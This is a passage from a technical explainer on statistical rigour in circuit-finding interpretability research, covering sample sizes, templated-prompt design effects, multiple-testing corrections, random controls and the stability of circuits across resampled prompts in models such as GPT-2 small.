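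The formula works poorly for components that affect few prompts. If a head affects one prompt in 100, a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of those prompts. The researcher would then estimate an effect of zero with a standard error of zero.

Most published samples are in the hundreds. The original IOI study averaged results over more than 200 pairs, and Zhang and Nanda used 500. *CircuitKIT* defaults to 256 examples for finding a circuit and another 256 for evaluating it. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, used 240 per dataset with each of five random seeds. At a CV of 1, using 200 to 500 independent prompts gives a relative error of 7% to 4.5%, which is small enough to tell whether a component has a sizeable effect.

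The standard error accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 examples to find each circuit, all of them prompts that the model answered correctly by a high margin. Adding more prompts of that kind would make the estimate more precise for high-margin prompts, but wouldn't show whether it holds for others.

### Telling two components apart

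Building a circuit requires comparisons between components, and these need more data than a single average. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two means. Without the term for random answers, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, \omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between two scores. For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size in 80% of experiments, $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

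Two heads with mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9 logits, and a standard deviation of 1.0 each, both have a CV of about 1. If the researcher tests each head on its own set of prompts, the variances add and $\omega^2$ is 2. The formula then gives $(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 / 0.1^2$, or about 1,570 prompts per head. At a CV of 0.5, it gives about 393.

Testing both heads on the same prompts usually takes fewer. If $r$ is the correlation between their effects across prompts, then

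$$\omega^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

In the example, this brings the requirement to $1{,}570 \times (1 - r)$ prompts, which is 785 at a correlation of 0.5 and 157 at 0.9. A positive correlation is likely for many pairs of components, because a prompt that strongly elicits the behaviour tends to increase the effects of all the main contributors. But if one head takes over when the other is inactive, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the comparison needs about 2,355 shared prompts.

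To benefit from the pairing, the researcher has to subtract one head's effect from the other's on every prompt and compute the standard error of those differences. Checking whether two separate error bars overlap ignores the correlation between the heads' effects. Most patching studies run every component on the same prompts, so researchers who saved the effect for each prompt can compute the differences without any more patching.

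Even with pairing, the edges near a circuit's cut-off are usually too close to distinguish. Distinguishing two edges whose means differ by 1%, at a CV of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, would take about 78,500 prompts. Comparing thousands of edges at once would take more, because each test needs a stricter significance level. With only a few hundred prompts, chance largely determines which of the two edges enters the circuit.

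### A case where 50 pairs were enough

Some conclusions don't need such fine distinctions. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied how models that take images and text keep track of which object is where. They patched activations between runs on two images, each showing three objects in a row or column. They used 50 pairs per condition in an early version of the study, then later raised this to 100 and compared the results.

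The comparison covered 132 combinations of experiment, model, type of image and direction. The measure for each was the probability of the answer that the patch should produce minus the probability of the original answer, at the layer where this gap was largest. Going from 50 to 100 pairs changed the gap by a median of 0.010, on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the 119 combinations that could be tested, five differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and none did after correction for the number of tests. The pattern across layers was also the same, so the conclusions drawn from 50 pairs held.

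This is likely because the main effects were large and consistent. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token in a late layer switches the model's answer on nearly every pair, so there is little variance to average out. In those experiments, the median change was 0.009 for one model and 0.003 for the other. Patching only the parts of the image that contained the objects often had a weak effect, and in those experiments the medians were 0.044 and 0.061, and the largest change was 0.234.

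The agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. In some combinations, the 100 pairs included the original 50, which halves any change. A test of 50 pairs against 50 others has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.56 standard deviations, so it would often miss smaller ones.

### Why 1,500 prompts can count as 49

The sample sizes so far assume that every prompt is an independent draw from the population. Prompts from one template are not independent draws if the population includes other wordings. For example, the IOI template "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument. Afterwards [B] said to [A]" describes no giving. If that makes a head less important, another hundred sentences from this template with new names will repeat the same deviation.

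To put a number on this, split the effect for prompt $j$ of template $t$ into the overall mean, a deviation that the whole template shares, and a deviation specific to the prompt:

$$S_{tj} = \mu_e + a_t + \varepsilon_{tj}$$

Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from $a_t$. This is also the correlation between two prompts from the same template. With $T$ templates and $m$ prompts from each, the shared deviations average out over only $T$ draws, while the specific ones average out over all $Tm$:

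$$\text{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{T} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{Tm} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Tm}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey statistics. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to safety tests built from templates and paraphrases.

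Suppose a researcher generates 100 prompts from each of 15 templates, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$, so the 1,500 prompts carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. At a CV of 1, the relative error is 14% instead of the 2.6% that the simple formula gives.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
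|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 3.7 | 41 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 30.7 | 49 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 300.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 1.6 | 94 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 1.0 | 150 |

With 15 templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed $T/\rho = 50$. A researcher should therefore add templates before adding prompts per template. Three prompts from each of 50 templates give an effective sample size nearly twice as large as 1,000 prompts from each of 15.

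The value $\rho = 0.3$ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At $\rho = 0.05$, the same 1,500 prompts would count as 252, and at 0.74 as only 20. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports the 0.74 for a small model's accuracy on school maths problems made from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. For coding tasks grouped by software project, it reports a typical correlation of only about 0.04. Neither correlation was measured on patching effects, so neither carries over to a patching study. A patching study can estimate its own $\rho$ from the individual effects it already has, and should do so separately for each component it makes claims about.

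Qiu's experiment confirms that the problem is serious in practice. With the total fixed at 100 maths problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, using 100 templates with 20 problems each. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the remaining variance, and going from 10 to 20 problems per template reduced the standard error by just 3%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates. However, the model ranking from only ten templates had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, which is encouraging for researchers who mainly want to rank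 components.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For each template, the researcher adds up the deviations of its prompts from the overall mean, then squares the total:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{j}(S_{tj} - \bar{S})\Big)^2}$$

When the deviations within a template are summed before squaring, they mostly cancel if they are unrelated but add up if they share a sign. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

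This method tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, and 15 templates are few. Qiu tested a similar method, a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, with coverage of 93% or more, provided $\rho$ was estimated from other data. Qiu advises using at least 15 templates just to estimate $\rho$.

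Fifteen may also overstate the number of distinct templates that Wang and colleagues used. Six of them begin with "Then,", and two differ only in whether the argument is followed by a comma and "and" or by a full stop. In 1,500 prompts with two names each from a list of 100, each name appears about 30 times, so if a head responds to particular names, its results will cluster by name as well as by template.

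If a researcher claims only that a head matters on these 15 templates, and samples all 15 equally, differences between templates add no sampling error. Only the variation within templates remains, and at a CV of 1 and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the relative error with 1,500 prompts is 2.2%. The same prompts give only a rough estimate for the task as a whole, and even that estimate assumes that the 15 templates are a random sample of the ways to word the task, which a hand-written list is not.

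### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop once the answer seems clear. The formulas above don't account for this, and each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to appear convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks.

The researcher first specifies the distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and the distribution of interventions, $\Pi$. If the claim is about one fixed set of heads, $\Pi$ always selects that set, and if it is about a family of interventions, $\Pi$ gives the probability of each one. The choice of $\Pi$ can greatly affect the result. In a test on a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the original network with a compressed version while swapping internal values between images. The two networks agreed 98% of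 the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

The method also needs a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Asiaee uses recovery and clips it, counting negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Clipping hides the cancellation between positive and negative effects. For example, a head with a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest has a true mean of 0 but a clipped mean of 0.25.

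If the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds for any distribution of such scores. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\theta$ is the true mean score and $\hat\theta_n$ is the average over $n$ prompts. An interval of ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 prompts. That is a high price when the scores barely vary. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the ordinary formula would ask for only 16, though it relies on an approximation that is poor in such small samples.

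To allow early stopping, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the true mean. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error, $\delta$, among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. Each interval then uses $\delta_n$ in place of $\delta$, which makes it wider. At 738 prompts, the margin is ±0.11 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,170 prompts.

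The researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Sampling them more often would bias the average, so Asiaee draws interventions from a mixture, $q_t = (1-\alpha)\Pi + \alpha\tilde{q}_t$, where $\tilde{q}_t$ is any distribution chosen using earlier results. Weighting each score by $\Pi/q_t$ corrects for the oversampling. Because the original distribution $\Pi$ is always part of the mixture, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$. The technique adapts only the choice of interventions, and the prompts must still come at random from $\mathcal{D}$, so it doesn't help when the claim concerns one fixed circuit.

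Adaptive sampling didn't save much in the experiments. On the image classifier, certifying a borderline case took a median of 1,217 samples with plain random sampling, and 1,708 and 3,800 with the two adaptive schemes. Plain sampling also had the lowest median for showing that fidelity was low, although the better adaptive scheme was faster in three of five matched runs.

Betting sequences made a much larger difference. For every candidate value $m$ of the true mean, the method imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether each new score $B_t$ will be above or below $m$:

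$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on past scores. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a capital of 20. The method therefore rejects every $m$ at which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. For example, suppose every score is 0.97 and the stake is always 0.5, the maximum that Asiaee allows. Against $m = 0.90$, the capital grows by 3.5% per prompt and reaches 20 after 88 prompts. Hoeffding's interval is no narrower for scores that vary so little, because its width depends only on $n$ and the range.

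Asiaee applied both methods to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, copying the heads' clean activations into corrupted runs. The table gives the number of samples needed to certify, at 95% confidence, that mean recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95. The limit was 2,000 samples.

| Circuit | Mean recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 | Not reached |
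| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 | Not reached |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 413 | 1,973 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 369 | 1,954 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 | 1,875 |

After 2,000 samples, the margin was about ±0.070 with Hoeffding and ±0.005 with betting. So about 100 prompts can support a strong claim about mean recovery, even if the results are checked repeatedly along the way, as long as recovery is consistently high and not too close to the threshold. For the 7-head circuit, the 0.95 threshold required 13 times as many samples as the 0.90 threshold, because the circuit's estimated recovery was only 0.959.

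The guarantee holds for one score, one pair of distributions and one claim chosen in advance. A researcher who scans many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction. Asiaee also notes that the method estimates an effect reliably but does not show that the proposed mechanism is the right one.

It doesn't solve the problem of templates either. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a program that picks one of 15 templates at random and fills in the names, its prompts are independent draws, and the certificate is valid for that program's output. For a claim about other wordings, each template counts as only one independent observation, so the researcher would have to average the scores within each one. That leaves 15 observations and a fixed-size Hoeffding margin of ±0.35. Betting does no better with so few observations. If all 15 averages were 0.97, it could rule out only means below about 0.53.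 Certifying a recovery of 0.90 would take at least 88 templates, drawn at random from the wordings the claim covers.

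## How can a real effect be told from chance when many components are tested?

Suppose a researcher patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and tests every average effect against zero at the 5% level. If no head matters, about seven will still appear significant, because 5% of 144 is 7.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. Testing all 32,491 edges would give about 1,625 false positives, more than twice the number of edges in a typical circuit.

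The tests are not independent because they all use the same prompts, so an unusual batch can shift the results for many heads at once. The expected number of false positives is still seven, but one batch may produce none and another twenty.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the researcher accepts an effect only if its p-value is below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect is zero. The chance of one or more false positives among all the heads is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

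This costs fewer prompts than one might expect, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly. The table assumes 80% power.

| Tests | p-value required | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Prompts needed, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 144 heads | 0.00035 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 32,491 edges | 0.0000015 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The bell curve is a poor approximation that far from the centre, though, especially for components that affect only a few prompts. Asiaee applies the same division to confidence intervals that don't assume a bell curve. With Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of ±0.05 for each of 144 heads takes 1,732 prompts with the correction and 738 without it. Asiaee recommends reporting the corrected intervals next to the uncorrected estimates, so that readers can see how much the selection matters.

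The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted effects. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ effects, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false positives. Suppose the five smallest of 144 p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0012 and 0.0016, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts two heads. With $q = 0.05$, the limit for the fifth p-value is 5 × 0.05/144, or 0.0017, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all five.

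The standard guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and backup heads may violate that condition. The procedure still suits a researcher who is building a circuit of several hundred edges and can tolerate a few that don't belong. Bonferroni is safer for a claim that one specific head matters.

Many circuit studies use neither. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations compares a head's average effect with those of the other heads, not with the noise in that average. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still pass the rule. A few very strong heads can also increase the standard deviation enough to hide moderate ones. *APP* (2025), a study of faster path patching, selects heads with a version of this rule and two further thresholds, then uses the resulting circuits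 as the ground truth for judging other methods.

### Why the top heads look stronger than they are

Picking the largest effects also exaggerates them. Suppose a researcher tests 144 heads on 100 prompts, every head has a true effect of zero, and effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Each head's average effect then has a standard error of 0.05 logits. If the errors are independent, the five highest averages will have a mean of about 0.11 logits instead of zero.

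The same bias affects heads that do matter. A head with a true effect of 0.30 is more likely to reach the top five if its measured effect is 0.35 than if it is 0.25. The bias is worst for heads near the cut-off and small for heads whose effects are many standard errors above the rest.

The remedy is to choose the heads on one set of prompts, the discovery set, and measure their effects on another, the held-out set. Chance errors on the held-out prompts did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. However, dividing the prompts makes both steps noisier. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims that includes held-out data and counts missing evidence as a failure.

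The held-out prompts need to differ from the discovery prompts in any feature that could skew the results. If both sets use the same 15 templates, any deviation shared by a template's prompts will appear in both, so testing on the second set won't correct it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which traces how cues in a prompt change a model's answer, patches the selected heads on examples not used to select them. But for four of its models, a held-out example can repeat a question from the discovery set with a different type of cue, so the two sets are not fully separate.

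### A non-zero effect, a large one and a task-specific one

With enough prompts, almost any head will have an effect that differs significantly from zero. For example, a true effect of 0.01 logits with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts is two standard errors from zero after 10,000 prompts, but it is only 0.3% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. To claim that an effect is large, the researcher has to either set a minimum size in advance and check that the whole confidence interval exceeds it, or compare the head with others.

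A large effect may not be specific to the task. If a head in the first layer helps the model recognise words, removing it will damage performance on IOI, arithmetic and almost every other task. Detecting this requires testing the same head on a second task, as in Li and Subramani's specificity gap.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested all three kinds of claim on GPT-2 small. Huang set each head's output to zero instead of patching in a value from another prompt, but the same statistics apply. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should then produce the fourth. Huang used 100 of these prompts for discovery and held out another 100 for testing. The score was the log-probability of the right word, measured in nats (natural-log units). Accuracy would have been a poor score because the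 intact model was right 99.5% of the time, and the right word's probability could fall a good deal without changing the model's answer.

Across all 144 heads, the rankings on the discovery prompts and the held-out prompts had a correlation of 0.974. Huang took the five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts and measured each again on the held-out prompts. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which divides the word's probability by about 1.5.

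Huang compared this average with two sets of controls, each with 1,000 random draws of five heads. In the first set, the heads came from anywhere in the model. The second set excluded the five selected heads but had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five. Huang matched the layers because four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, and early heads might matter more in general.

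| | Mean effect on copying (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No random draw in either control had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001. But the ranking is so stable that the top five heads were almost certain to have a larger effect than five random ones, so the p-value adds little to what the correlation of 0.974 already shows. The controls are more useful for judging the size of the selected heads' effect, which is about 14 times that of typical heads and eight times that of typical heads in the same layers.

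To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang zeroed the same heads on simple addition problems and subtracted the effect there from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, against an average of 0.011 for random heads, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The first result implies that zeroing these heads reduced performance on addition by about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds of the reduction on copying. Much of the effect on copying may therefore be general disruption. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test, with a p-value of 0.001.

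Addition is a weak comparison task because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right. An effect on the log-probability of answers the model can't produce is little evidence of whether the heads support some other ability. Huang concludes that the effect recurs on new prompts and exceeds matched controls, but that the evidence doesn't establish that the heads contribute specifically to copying in GPT-2 small, let alone by what mechanism.

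The study also documents a coding error that no significance test would catch. A natural way to write the code zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. The effects from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads had none in common. These effects could be perfectly repeatable on held-out prompts and still not be the effects of the heads being tested.

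### A single random control set can mislead

Huang could draw 1,000 control sets with almost no extra computation, because the effect of each set was an average of single-head effects that were already available. Removing several heads together requires a new run for every control set, so researchers often use only one set.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for heads that continue repeated sequences in three larger models. In Pythia 1B, removing 11 such heads reduced accuracy on 2,000 synthetic sequences from 4.05% to zero. But removing one control set of random heads, with as many from each layer as the original set, raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more control sets for each model.

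| Model | Intact model | Original control set | Mean of eight further sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, any of the nine draws would have led to the same conclusion. In Pythia 1B, a researcher with only the original set might have concluded that random heads strongly suppress copying. Another random set would have misled in the opposite direction, because removing it reduced accuracy to 0.65%, a drop 84% as large as the one from removing the selected heads. Xu ran three more experiments to explain the jump to 36% but found no consistent mechanism.

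Xu recommends at least five control sets if the first has a large effect or one with an unexpected sign, and considers one set enough if the effect is small. Both numbers seem too low. One control set may leave accuracy near the intact model's when others would not, as the range for Pythia 1B illustrates. With five sets, the p-value is 1/6 even if the circuit has a larger effect than all five, and getting below the conventional 0.05 takes at least 20 sets.

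Random controls also have to match the circuit in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeated circuit discovery in many defensible ways and measured how often two analyses led to different claims. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, random circuits appeared more consistent, with different claims in 68% of pairs, compared with 73% for discovered circuits. But a random circuit of more than 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP block in the model, so all the large random circuits led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, claims differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

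Patching random heads tests only whether the choice of heads matters, not whether the patched values carry the right information. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore adds a second patching control, which keeps the same heads and positions but takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule and entirely different tokens. Any recovery that remains must come from content that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if the ordinary patch beats both controls.

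### Shi and colleagues' tests for whole circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built a set of formal tests to provide that reference. They tested three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- Preservation: the circuit performs the task as well as the full model.
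- Localization: without the circuit, the model can't perform the task.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

Each property has a strict test. The null hypothesis is that the circuit *is* ideal, so a circuit passes if the data fail to reject that hypothesis.

For preservation, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points:

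$$\left|\,P(\text{circuit outscores model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

For localization, the null hypothesis is that the score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the two scores, then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

Removing any edge from a circuit changes the score a little, so a test of minimality needs a reference distribution of the changes caused by removing irrelevant edges. To estimate it, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Their null hypothesis for a circuit edge is that removing it has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge more than 90% of the time. If they reject this for even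 one edge, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, they conclude that the circuit is not minimal.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that a compiler built from a known program, so the right circuit is certain. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit completes variable names in Python documentation in a four-layer model. The other two are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small.

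| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, while the appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges stand out from irrelevant ones.

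The four circuits from trained models failed the preservation test by a wide margin. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 3–10%. But the test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit would therefore fail if it scored just 0.001 logits lower on every prompt, but would pass if it scored 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest.

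A circuit can also pass a test because there is too little data to detect its flaws. The induction circuit passed the localization test on a dataset of 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal. With enough prompts, any slightly imperfect circuit will fail, for the same reason that a head's tiny effect will eventually become statistically significant.

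In practice, failing on minimality means that a circuit contains edges it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, and could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

### Comparing circuits with random circuits

In two looser tests, the null hypothesis is instead that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes if the data reject it. To test preservation, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had enough edges. The tested circuit passes if its probability of being closer to the full model than a random circuit is significantly above 90%, which means it must beat at least 96 of the 100.

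All four circuits from trained models beat some larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. Even the 90% result is not decisive, because a random circuit of that size almost always lacks something important. If a task needed 50 particular edges and each was included independently with 90% probability, only 0.5% of random circuits would contain them all.

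The localization test compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random edges. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when the edges could come from anywhere in the model.

On IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they set them to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same on IOI. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit. They also found that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

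*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Shi and colleagues' strict tests as evidence that many published circuits are not both sufficient and necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the tests as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, but argues that researchers should extend them beyond circuits. Shi and colleagues warn that the looser tests depend heavily on the size of the random circuits, and that a researcher could try different settings until a circuit passes. They also kept each task's original prompts and corruption, so a pass doesn't show that the circuit would pass with different ones.

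### The dead salmon argument

Random heads and random circuits come from the same trained model, so comparing against them can't show whether the method would also find an impressive circuit in a model that has learned nothing.

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a version of this problem that such corrections alone can't fix. It cites findings that several methods, including circuit discovery in toy models, return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

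Its own experiments use probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The signal is real, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove it. It is probably already in the words themselves, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to detect. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

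The argument calls for a null model that keeps the architecture but destroys the computation that the researcher wants to explain. The researcher runs the whole method on the real network and on $B$ randomised ones, and computes the same statistic $T$ each time, such as the faithfulness of the best circuit. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The procedure also accounts for selection, because it repeats the search on every randomised network. If the real circuit was chosen as the best of thousands of candidates, each circuit it is compared with was chosen the same way.

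A fully randomised model is a weak baseline for activation patching. GPT-2 small with random weights doesn't perform IOI, so its clean and corrupted runs give almost the same logit difference. Calculating recovery then means dividing by a number near zero, and the raw effects are so small that nearly any head in the trained model would have a larger one. The comparison therefore shows little more than that training matters, which few people would doubt. Less extreme baselines are more informative, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several, including randomising a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint and shuffling the labels.

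Shuffling is the easiest method to adapt. Suppose a researcher has the effects of all 144 heads on 500 pairs. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to reverse the sign of all 144 effects, as if it were arbitrary which name counted as correct. The researcher then recomputes the 144 averages and records the largest absolute value. After 1,000 rounds, a head counts as significant if the absolute value of its real average is larger than 95% of these maxima. This needs no further patching, and it is usually less conservative than Bonferroni because it preserves the correlations between heads within each pair. If the claim covers other wordings, one coin toss should decide the sign for all pairs that share a template.

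*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its response to researchers who would attribute these faults to particular methods and expect better methods to remove them. The paper also accepts that exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, doesn't need statistical tests.

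Comparison with a null model cannot show which of several good circuits is the right one. Suppose components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output perfectly, so all three circuits would outperform any null model. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the model then outputs 1 while that circuit predicts 0. In real models, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

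## Does the same circuit come back when the prompts are redrawn?

Redrawing the prompts changes every average effect slightly, which can swap one edge for another near a circuit's cut-off. Other edges may then change too. Suppose a researcher scores six edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the five with the highest scores. The numbers are invented, and A, B and C are attention heads.

| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
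|---|---|---|
| Input → A | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| A → output | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B → output | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| C → output | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Input → B | 0.302 | 0.297 |
| Input → C | 0.298 | 0.303 |

On sample 1, the cut-off drops the edge from the input to C. Head C then has no input, so the usual pruning step, which Wu and colleagues also apply, removes C's edge to the output. The final circuit runs through A and B. On sample 2, the same two steps remove both of B's edges, so the final circuit runs through A and C.

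The two circuits share two of six edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33, although no score changed by more than 0.005. Without the pruning, they would have shared four of six. Even with 500 independent prompts, a score of 0.3 would have a standard error of 0.013 at a CV of 1, so the choice between B and C is close to a coin toss. (*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes abstaining on such borderline components.)

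### One hundred redrawn datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested this on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. For each combination of task and model, they made 100 bootstrap datasets, ran EAP-IG on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561.

If two circuits have the same number of edges and a Jaccard index of $J$, the share of its edges that each has in common with the other is

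$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 0.561}{1.561} \approx 0.72.$$

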